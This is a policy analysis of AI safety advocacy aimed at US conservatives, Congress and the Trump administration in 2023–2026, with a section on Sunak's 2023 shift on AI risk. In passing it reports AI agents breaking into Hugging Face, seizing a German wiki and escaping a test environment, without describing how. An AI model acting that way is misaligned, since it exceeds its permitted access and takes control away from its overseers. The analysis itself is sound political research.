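The argument from concern for the family most readily supports laws about children and jobs. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Toscano and Stone report that about 80% of American voters want Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children, and 76% want employers to report layoffs caused by AI. The survey came from the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns on these questions. A legislator could help pass both laws and sincerely believe they had acted on the argument, without doing anything about the development of superintelligence.

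Distrust of large technology companies gives a more direct reason to restrain developers. The argument is that government should limit these companies' power because a few firms will control how people learn and earn a living, the people running them despise conservative values, and nobody can hold them to their promises. Liability laws and the right of states to regulate AI fit this conclusion, as do demands for chatbots with conservative opinions or for the free release of powerful models to prevent a monopoly. One reader of the debate about Miller's speech suspected that many conservative critics were simply annoyed that chatbots disagreed with them, and would change their minds if the chatbots agreed.

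### Competition with China

Arguments about China reach officials who have little interest in religion or the family. The basic version runs:

1. Advanced AI will do much to decide which country is strongest.
2. China is the main rival of the United States and would use a lead in AI against it.
3. The United States must therefore stay ahead.

AE Studio adds that an AI Americans cannot control would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese AI would, so the United States must lead in safety as well as capability. An official can accept the basic argument without this addition, and officials who accept both still favor different policies depending on what else they believe.

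| Policy | What the official must also believe | A reason to accept the frame but refuse the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Unreliable or easily stolen AI makes the country weaker | Tests take time, and China may skip them |
| Export controls on AI chips | China cannot soon replace the chips it is denied | Controls cost American firms sales and encourage Chinese chipmaking |
| A treaty with China | Both countries would lose by building superintelligence, and each could detect cheating | China might build in secret |
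| Faster development | Loss of control is unlikely, or engineers can prevent it as they go | A lead is worthless if nobody controls the system |

The security case for testing is that an army cannot rely on a system that behaves unpredictably, and that a model foreign spies can copy does not stay an advantage for long. An official who accepts this may support government tests and better security at AI companies. The same official may want the tests to cover theft and foreign sabotage but not whether the model would resist being shut down.

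Export controls appeal to security conservatives because the burden falls partly on China. The controls can also give American developers time for safety work, but they don't require developers to use it that way. An advocate who wins tighter controls but no domestic rules may have helped American companies race with a larger lead.

In his talk, Miller argues for a treaty on the grounds that neither the United States nor China can win the race to superintelligence. The only winner, he says, would be the superintelligence itself, and once both governments understand this, neither will be tempted to break a ban.

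Whether Miller is right about the temptation depends on how likely the United States is to lose control of a superintelligence it builds. Compared with both countries holding back, the United States gains W by building one it can control and loses L by building one it cannot. If p is the probability that it cannot, building while China holds back is worth (1 − p)W − pL, which is positive when p is less than W/(W + L). If losing control would be ten times as bad as winning would be good, the United States has a reason to cheat when p is below about 9%. Miller puts the chance of extinction from superintelligence well above 50%, so he sees no temptation. An official who puts it at 5% would see one, and would suspect that Beijing sees it too.

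The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. Someone who thinks extinction would be a thousand times as bad as victory would be good would refuse to build if the chance of extinction were above about 0.1%. But officials who reason like that already take extinction risk seriously, and the China frame was supposed to reach those who don't. With officials who don't, the advocate has to explain loss of control before bringing up the treaty.

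Ronald Reagan negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union, and a Republican who is hostile to China may likewise accept an agreement with it that serves American interests and allows inspection.

The basic argument about China leads most directly to the conclusion that the US should develop AI faster. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) points out that an administration which treats technological primacy as essential to security can call any slowdown dangerous. Yáñez-Richards reports that Trump himself alleged a conspiracy against data centres and said it helped only China. An advocate who begins by stressing the Chinese threat therefore risks strengthening the case against regulation, especially if the meeting ends before control comes up.

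### Republicans who disagree with one another

The factions met at Miller's conference. *The Verge*'s report, excerpted in *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech*, describes Miller confronting Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, who had just praised technology founders as heroes. Miller told him that the AI industry "shares virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism".

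Religious and populist conservatives distrust the industry most. Hawley has said that AI works "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" and serves a rich and powerful elite. The Institute for Family Studies, where Toscano and Stone published their survey, has repeatedly opposed preemption, a federal law that would stop states from regulating AI. An advocate can begin with children, jobs or the power of the companies, and probably won't need to persuade this faction that government may act.

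Security conservatives judge AI by what it does for American power. *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, by the philosopher Peter Singer, recounts that in September 2026 the Department of War posted that America would keep dominating AI, above the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". The same month, Sankar, whose company sells to the military, compared the preoccupation with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. But theft of American technology alarmed the lawmakers AE Studio met, who were also thinking about national security. An advocate would need to know which worry comes first for a particular official.

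Technology investors and libertarians want fewer rules. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, has said that helping American companies win means "getting a lot of red tape out of the way". Marc Andreessen, another investor, called developing AI a "moral obligation" in a 2023 essay. Investors have money at stake and libertarians object to regulation on principle, so the same argument may not persuade both. AE Studio hopes to win over people like Andreessen by arguing that alignment makes products better. That argument might justify private spending on research, but not a law.

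Toscano and Stone showed nearly 6,200 Americans statements from several of these people without saying who had made them. The sample combined a national survey with larger groups in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, Tennessee and Utah. Sixty per cent of voters agreed with Pope Leo's statement, 44% with Hawley's, 35% with Sacks's and 32% with Andreessen's. The ranking partly reflects the wording, since few people would object to Pope Leo's appeal to moral discernment, while Andreessen called AI possibly the best thing civilisation has ever created. Still, a Republican who fears that his voters are enthusiastic about AI is probably mistaken.

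In an experiment within the same survey, Toscano and Stone told each respondent that a local candidate, randomly described as Republican or Democratic, held one of three positions on AI, then asked whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Trump voters favoured Republicans who would make companies liable for harm to children. Nationally, they were roughly neutral about candidates who supported preemption, but in Michigan and Louisiana, Republican-aligned voters reacted strongly against such candidates. The researchers advise caution about how people say they will vote. For an advocate, the results are most useful with a legislator who already agrees but fears the voters. They don't cover donors or party leaders, who may matter more.

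### The Engagious message tests

The research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August 2026. It used dial tests, in which participants turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a message as they hear it. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) does not disclose who commissioned the work, how many people took part or how they scored each passage.

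The recommended message starts with present problems such as lost jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children. It moves on to an AI system that escaped its test environment, then to possible catastrophes, and ends with six policies:

- tests of AI systems by the Department of Energy;
- mandatory reporting of worrying incidents;
- a "kill switch" for emergencies;
- stronger export controls on chips;
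- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing;
- more local control over data centres.

In the first round, participants supported the policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. As evidence of future danger, the script cited warnings from Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't accept it. García Martínez had opened her British briefings with a similar appeal to company heads and scientists, which worked well in Parliament but might fail with an American conservative who distrusts the industry.

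For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizeable persuasive effect. But it also changed the script in other ways, such as by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction, and there was no comparison group, so the improvement cannot be credited to the story alone.

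Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation", because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that government would enforce them badly. Conservatives were also more afraid than liberals of China obtaining chips. Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China unconstrained, and this concern led most of them to support a binding international agreement.

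The message tests give only limited support to a separate conservative case. Engagious thinks one story works for both sides, with different details, and did not report testing Miller's arguments about God or marriage. Focus groups also do not show how an official would respond. Participants listen to a script for about an hour and have no obligation to vote a particular way, while a legislator works under political constraints and has to settle who will pay for AI testing. Many officials had also probably heard of the Hugging Face attack by the autumn, so it would no longer surprise them.

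### The danger of a party issue

Sotala had expected to like Miller's talk, since he thinks it worthwhile to address conservatives in terms of their own values. But he objected that Miller wanted to keep AI from becoming a partisan issue and yet presented it as a project of conservatives' enemies. Liberals who heard this might support AI because conservatives hated it, or even treat the speech as a list of ways to use AI against conservatives. Miller also named rationalists among the people with contempt for religion, though their community includes many critics of superintelligence. Sotala feared that the audience would dismiss some of the people who understood the problem best.

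Miller replied that different audiences need different emphases. Conservatives care more about the dignity of work and the sanctity of marriage, so he talks to them about unemployment and artificial partners. With liberals he would talk about the gap between AI trillionaires and everybody else. He wants arguments that persuade each side about equally, so that the issue doesn't become associated with one side.

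This is a good defence of choosing different examples, but it doesn't cover everything Miller said. A speaker can discuss marriage with one group and inequality with another without insulting anyone. But Miller also called AI developers "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith", which is an insult, and liberals can watch the video on YouTube. Sotala suggested telling conservatives that even liberals are alarmed by what chatbots do to relationships, which would keep the focus on family and present liberals as allies.

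For now, ordinary Americans' views on whether AI is risky differ little by party. In a June 2026 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 84.2% of Republicans, 85.2% of Democrats and 86.8% of independents saw at least some risk to society. Opinions on AI's economic effects already differ more by party, and *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that researchers worry politicians could exploit the difference.

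In September 2026, after the Wisconsin survey, the Trump administration began to cast effective altruists as the enemy, according to Gold's *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (2026). AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that the White House accused them in a memo of preferring "shrimp over families". The administration was thus using family and nation, the values that Miller and AE Studio had appealed to, against the movement behind much AI safety work. Conservative pitches probably did not cause this hostility, which Singer traces to OpenAI's July incident and the warnings from Anthropic that followed.

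The pitches did give opponents material for an attack, though. Miller says Sacks attacked Humans First, an AI safety group Miller belongs to, as a front that effective altruists were using to turn the right against the industry. Sacks also shared an article alleging that effective altruists had "infiltrated" the conservative movement. Miller, who is both a conservative and an effective altruist, considers the charge a smear. But a Republican legislator who hears it may become wary of anyone with ties to effective altruism, however conservative their argument.

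Effective altruists disagree about how to respond. One told Miller that some in the movement might welcome Trump's hostility, because it could attract young people on the left and Republicans might soon lose power. Miller answered that this would turn effective altruism into another left-wing activist movement, and that conservatives would then be right to see it as an enemy.

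## Members of Congress and the White House, 2023 to 2026

By the second week of September 2026, dozens of American lawmakers from both parties were promoting new ways to regulate advanced AI. Advocates had spent about three years telling congressional offices that people might lose control of such systems. But the proposals also came during a series of AI incidents and public warnings, two months before the midterm elections.

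### Briefings in Washington

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was, by its own account, the first advocacy group to ask Congress for laws strong enough to reduce existential risk substantially. It wanted the government to license the most powerful AI systems and independent auditors to evaluate them. In two years its staff held 406 meetings with congressional staffers, which was about four a week but less than one for each of the 535 voting members' offices. Its eight briefings, on subjects such as education, cybersecurity and work, reached more than 150 staffers.

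CAIP's director estimated that an average staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, which a single meeting could use up. Even so, CAIP says three offices accepted its edits to draft bills, including changes that widened the powers of a safety office. It also recognised its own phrasing in a letter to AI company heads from Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican it had endorsed. The edits are better evidence of influence because anyone with both drafts can see what changed, whereas Kean could have picked up similar phrases elsewhere.

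CAIP closed in 2025 when its funding ran out. Former staff partly blame donors, who they say prefer research to advocacy, and partly their own mistakes, such as hiring too quickly. They don't claim to know how much difference the meetings made.

ControlAI started its British campaign in 2024 and began briefing Congress in mid-2025. It asks for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. This was a hard request to make in Washington, where another advocate had found that staffers usually responded to any mention of a ban or a pause with blank stares and soon ended the meeting.

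ControlAI says it has briefed "over 100 members of Congress and staff" and held "100+ briefings for members of Congress and staff". The first figure counts people and the second counts meetings, but neither shows how many of those briefed were members rather than staff. The British campaign has a more concrete result, 125 signatures. ControlAI also helped Americans send more than 195,000 messages to their elected officials, so an office that changed its position might have been responding to voters as much as to the briefing.

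The AI Policy Network also lobbies Congress. Legis1 lists "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence" among the subjects the network wants officials to know about. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official and the network's president of government affairs, testified at a House hearing in June 2025. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes two members' responses. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, said Beall had made clear that superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats, and asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

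In the official transcript (U.S. Congress, 2025), the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi plays a clip from *The Matrix* in which humans fight an AI army that has escaped their control. He then warns that China is trying to dominate artificial general intelligence (AGI) and would use it to suppress Americans. The film is about losing control of AI, but he mainly warns about a rival state having the technology. Tokuda and Krishnamoorthi might both count as taking AGI seriously, but they would not necessarily vote for the same bill.

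Senators can call meetings that advocacy groups could not arrange. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) describes the plan for an hour-long private briefing on 16 September 2026, open to senators of both parties. The planned speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute and has long argued for more caution about AI. Cotra, an independent researcher, had investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so she could tell senators about an incident that had already happened. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak.

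No senator is known to have changed position because of the briefing. It also came too late to affect that month's decisions. On the same morning, Everett and Gold reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026) that the window for Congress to act before the midterms was "essentially shut".

### Counting the members who talk about it

According to advocates, the AI Policy Network keeps a running count of members of Congress who publicly discuss AGI or loss of control. The count reportedly stood at about 40 in mid-2026, or 7% of Congress, and was doubling at a steady rate. No public copy of the list is known, so the doubling time cannot be checked, and it is unclear whether a member qualifies by sponsoring a bill, giving a speech or using either term once.

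*What Washington says about AGI*, an independent count from January 2026, describes its method in more detail. The author used one AI model to search for every member's public statements on AI and another to score how seriously each member took AGI. Roughly 20 members took it seriously, with no clear difference between the parties. The author warns that the exercise was subjective and noisy. The two counts may well apply different tests, so the difference between these 20 members and the network's 40 half a year later may not mean that the number doubled.

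NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* found a striking divide between the parties. That doesn't necessarily contradict the January count, because members can disagree along party lines about AI in general while so few have spoken about AGI that a party split on it would be hard to detect.

A member's concern can also fade. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* draws on a Politico report on industry lobbying, in which the California Democrat Ted Lieu had gone from "freaked out" about AI to unconvinced by the case for alarm. In the same report, Senator Todd Young said that the more people learned about AI models, the more comfortable they became with what the government had already done. In July 2026 Lieu introduced a bill to require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems. Lobbyists and advocates may each have influenced him,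 but so may the Hugging Face attack, which took place that same month.

### July to September 2026

OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki for two months, according to Stan, and Anthropic disclosed a similar scare of its own. These incidents were already public when Congress returned from its summer break. The main events ran as follows:

- 23 July: Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. On the same day Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a general framework for advanced AI. Both dates come from WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.
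- 3 September: Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. OpenAI released its Astra model that day, and its president said it might qualify as AGI.
- 8 September: Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".
- 9 September: the Florida Republican Anna Paulina Luna called for a special session of Congress on AI, and two House members from different parties announced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Sanders invited senators to his briefing. That week Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI that his subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face attack.
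- 12 September: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed within hours.
- 13 September: the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, warned against emergency legislation.
- 14 September: Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax.
- 15 September: Axios reported that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their older bill to assess AI systems.
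- 16 September: Sanders's briefing was due to take place, and 20 organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding safety standards.

### Events or preparation

The timing strongly suggests that events caused the surge, because advocates had been holding meetings for years and it came only in the week Coxon resigned. In Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, Sam Silverman, a technology policy adviser, says most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time and calls it a wake-up call. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes a letter in which Hawley and Blumenthal gave a similar explanation, writing that the recent attacks had "removed lingering doubts" about the harm AI agents could do.

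In an earlier case, thorough briefing produced little. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* reports that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held three closed briefings on AI for all senators and nine further forums during the 2023–2024 Congress. Schumer gave his speakers more access than most advocates will ever have, but attention then lapsed until Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public.

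The other reading is that briefings prepared officials to recognise the events and gave them something to propose. In Transformer's article on unfavourable governments, Jess Whittlestone recommends writing policies that have no chance yet, so that they are ready when an incident makes politicians want them. Several proposals were ready. Sanders announced his ban five days before Coxon resigned, then cited Coxon's warning in support of it, as Common Dreams reported. Legis1 names the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as one that fits the AI Policy Network's lobbying. The FRONTIER Act may have existed in draft before the Hugging Face attack, since Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates it to June.

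Some members were worried before the summer as well. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a House roundtable in April 2026 at which Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, doubted that Congress would put up guardrails in time. Beall was on the panel, this time warning that the country could lose its edge in AI if Congress ignored national security. But Anthropic had just announced Mythos, and many of those present said it worried them, so even here the effect of preparation is hard to separate from the effect of an event.

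Advocates had a common list of demands eight days after Coxon left, which would have been difficult without earlier work. The signatories of the 16 September letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), ask for government-set standards, mandatory independent audits and protection for stronger state laws. They range from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Their agreement doesn't mean that any senator adopted the list.

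Other people were trying to influence the same offices. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that OpenAI contacted congressional offices on 9 September urging them to act. Its head of global affairs wrote that the "AI policy window is open, for now" and that the company meant to use it. That week, a staffer could have received emails about AI from safety groups, constituents and OpenAI, whose agents had caused the alarm.

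Separating the two readings would require comparing briefed offices with similar offices that had no briefing. If preparation mattered, the briefed offices should have acted sooner in September or asked for different things, such as rules on loss of control rather than only better cybersecurity. ControlAI or the AI Policy Network could start by publishing which offices they met and when. The comparison would still have the same weakness as in Britain, since offices choose whether to accept a meeting. The two causes may also interact. A briefing that seemed to achieve nothing in 2025 might have helped an official understand the Hugging Face attack in 2026, and measuring its effect before the attack would have missed this.

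Events probably explain why so many members acted at once. Earlier advocacy may better explain what some of them asked for, especially where they already had a bill, but the public record doesn't show whether any particular briefing changed a member's position.

### Four legislators respond

Every member of Congress heard about the incidents within a few weeks. Four prominent members chose remedies that largely fit their existing beliefs, as one would expect from Weible and Nohrstedt's account of beliefs as shortcuts.

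Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, sees AI as another case of a few very rich people gaining power over everyone else. In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he asks how people will live if machines take their jobs, and whether AI will make society freer or give "even more power to the Oligarchs". The risk of extinction fits easily into this view because he can blame the same companies for it. His office says his bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a regulator has written safety rules, and direct the government to seek international agreements. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

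Sanders is already persuaded, but he lacks votes. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that other Democrats preferred narrower measures, such as safety reviews or compulsory reporting of catastrophic risks. An advocate would help him more by finding co-sponsors than by briefing him again.

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, reaches similar conclusions from his populist distrust of the companies that build AI. In September he opened an investigation of OpenAI, which he could do himself because he chaired the subcommittee on disaster management. He also asked for a vote on his bill with Blumenthal, which would set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. That vote depended on Senate leaders, and most bills need the support of 60 of the 100 senators. The president, who leads Hawley's party, was meanwhile dismissing the danger.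 Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy also have a bill that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' operators and developers.

Ted Cruz's position is harder to determine, but his public words are consistent with taking some of the dangers of AI seriously while distrusting the people who warn about them. The Texas Republican chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, through which much AI legislation would pass. On 9 September he told a television audience "This is scary stuff" and said he hoped to make progress on a bill that the Democrat Amy Klobuchar was writing. The bill would require developers to test their models with government experts, and it dealt with nuclear and biological threats that AI might make possible. Hindustan Times reported that Cruz also shared posts questioning whether Coxon was working with non-profits that give to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision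 to leave was his own.

Cruz also had to keep together people who wanted different bills. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the talks in Cruz's committee. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, had expected senators to introduce a bill as early as the week of 14 September, but no bill text had appeared when that week began.

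House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, put the race with China first. He said in a television interview on 13 September that if Congress rushed to regulate AI "we will lose the race to China", which he called a threat to every American. He preferred a partnership with AI companies and suggested that Congress meet with their executives. He made clear that the House would not act before its six-week election break. Luna wanted a special session, and some Democrats asked Johnson to delay the break until safeguards had passed, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

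Johnson had his own constraints, including four remaining legislative days and a president who opposed regulation. He also limited what others could do, because the Speaker largely decides which bills reach the floor. A House member fully convinced of extinction risk in September would still have had nothing to vote on. Johnson did support new limits on exporting AI chips to China in November, so he was not against every AI law.

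### The president and those around him

Trump's public position changed several times. According to Hindustan Times, he had earlier favoured kill switches and other safety measures, while warning that heavy regulation could make the United States lose the technology race. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In another post, he asked when the leaders of any industry had called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Trump treated warnings from company heads, which British parliamentarians had found persuasive, as a reason for suspicion.

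Vice President JD Vance had taken a similar position in public. Whittlestone recalls him saying "I'm not here to talk about AI safety" at the Paris summit in early 2025. The remark was about the administration's priorities and doesn't show whether he thinks loss of control is possible, which an advocate would need to find out before meeting him.

Several people with access to Trump opposed strict regulation or had other priorities. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, joined Cruz in sharing posts that questioned Coxon's independence. Taylor Budowich, a former Trump adviser who runs a group supporting the president's AI agenda, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism". Johnson said he had told Trump about his idea of meeting AI executives. No AI safety organisation is publicly known to have put the extinction argument to Trump in person.

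The best-documented case of private access is that of Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that he had built a close relationship with Trump and lobbied for months before the administration agreed, in December 2025, to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* had earlier mentioned his reported visits to Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. In November 2026 Huang resigned after admitting an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Trump lobbied Nvidia's board directly, and the board reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned.

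Huang got the policy change he wanted after a long private effort, a sequence that accounts of AI safety briefings usually lack. This doesn't prove that he persuaded Trump, since the sale also had commercial attractions and nobody has published what Huang said to him. But it is some evidence that individual access can matter. It also suggests that an advocate might need a relationship lasting months and the ability to return whenever a competing argument comes up.

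On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, the Associated Press reported. Trump described the accord as morally binding, but it has no legal force. The organisations that wrote to the Senate on 16 September had also asked for outside audits, and had argued that voluntary commitments are limited to what companies will accept.

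Trump signed a document supporting outside checks on AI two weeks after writing that the country needed only a strong president. This changed his public stance, but it is much weaker evidence that his beliefs changed. The agreement was voluntary, so he could sign it without contradicting anything he had said against regulation, and while still thinking extinction risk was a hoax.

The record of the government's AI testing body is similarly mixed. In 2025 the administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, without mentioning loss of control, as Transformer reported at the time. By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how the center's mission and staffing have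 changed. Until those questions are answered, the new name is poor evidence that anyone there is working on the risks of superintelligence.

Even Sanders thinks Trump might still be persuaded. He told McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, that the president is a good politician who "changes his mind every day". If so, an advocate might persuade Trump in one meeting, but the effect might not last. If Ségerie is right that a president's views are roughly the average of his advisers', then Sacks and others who see Trump regularly would influence him more than a single excellent briefing.

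### After the midterms

On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers. By 1 December they held at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centres, so many of these voters may have been thinking about electricity bills.

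None of the main proposals had become law by the start of December.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Position by 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan (D), Obernolte (R) | Require audits and incident reports, and let the government suspend development in an emergency | Trahan was rewriting it, perhaps without Obernolte |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Make developers keep a way to shut systems down, and let the government order a shutdown | Lieu planned to push it in the new Congress |
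| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a regulator exists | Introduced in both chambers in September |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Set up a federal programme to assess AI systems | Sponsors asked for a vote in September |
| Senate bill on catastrophic risk | Klobuchar (D), Cruz (R), Thune (R) | Require developers to test models with government experts | Still in negotiation when last reported in September |
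| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Direct a federal agency to write standards for controlling AI agents | Announced in September |
| Limits on AI chip exports | Members of both parties | Restrict sales of advanced chips to China | Party leaders in the House supported adding them to the annual defence bill |

Any of these bills that has not passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Obernolte was trying to beat that deadline with the summer's bill, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Trahan had less reason to hurry. An early draft of the FRONTIER Act would have limited state AI laws, a restriction many Democrats oppose, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom*. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It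 would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The audit requirement is much closer to what advocates have been warning about, though Amodei and Coxon had also publicly warned about recursive self-improvement.

The chip limits appeared closest to passing. Huang's scandal and the administration's chip approvals had built support for them, and they appealed to members who wanted to stay ahead of China, whether or not those members feared losing control of AI.

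The election also brought in people who had already made up their minds about AI. Abdul El-Sayed, the new Democratic senator from Michigan, wants to ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, won a House seat. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Moran as one of its three chairs. Incoming committee leaders opposed plans for a special House committee on AI because they did not want to lose their own authority over the subject.

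Persuading individual Republicans still matters because Senate Democrats, with 56 seats, need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most legislation requires. Trump can veto whatever passes, and overriding him takes two thirds of each chamber, which means about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if all members vote. Hawley, Moran and Obernolte have put their names to AI safety bills, but none has yet had to vote to override their own party leader's veto of one.

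## Rishi Sunak's 2023 summit and Gavin Newsom's decisions on California's AI bills

Most members of Congress can do little about AI without their colleagues' votes. Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister from October 2022 to July 2024, and Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, could do more on their own. Sunak could create a new government body, fund it and invite other countries to a summit without passing a law. Newsom could sign or veto any bill the state legislature sent him.

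### Sunak's change of emphasis in spring 2023

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper on AI that mentioned existential risk only in passing and called it unlikely. The white paper continued a light-touch approach in which existing regulators would oversee how people used AI, and nobody would regulate the technology itself. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) dates this approach to the years after the Brexit vote. In April the government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million. The same month Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, warned in the *Financial Times* that the race to build "God-like AI" could destroy humanity.

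On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) lists the risks they discussed as "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". According to Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI*, Sunak had not publicly acknowledged an existential threat from AI before.

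TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) cites two people with knowledge of the meeting, who said that Sunak surprised his guests by asking about the dangers after some polite talk about the economy. He asked why they had signed a declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The statement that fits this description is the one ControlAI later showed to British parliamentarians, but it came out on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen it early, or the two people may have merged separate conversations. Without this conflict in dates, the declaration would be the best candidate for what had alarmed him.

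In early June, Matt Clifford, who was advising Sunak on the taskforce, also warned that AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans" within two years (The Irish Times, *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons*, 2023). On 18 June the government appointed Hogarth to lead the taskforce (Reuters, 2023). Sunak had already spoken publicly about existential threats by then, so the appointment looks more like a result of his concern than a cause of it. Hogarth's April essay might have contributed to that concern, but there is no published evidence that Sunak read it.

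Organisations worried about extinction were also in touch with Downing Street. That summer the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, presented Sunak's AI advisers with a paper on regulating the most powerful models. Haydn Belfield, who worked at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, said such groups had been petitioning the government for years. He doubted that they had become better at it, and thought the world had simply got worse.

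### A subject that suited him

AI safety fitted Sunak's existing ambitions for British technology. Two days after seeing the three company heads, he met Sundar Pichai of Google's parent company. The UK government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023) records that they discussed Britain's ambition to be a "science and technology superpower". In June he told a technology conference in London that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety". On that view, he could take up safety without giving up growth. The Tony Blair Institute similarly argued that effective regulation could attract talented people and firms. It also proposed that the taskforce report directly to the prime minister.

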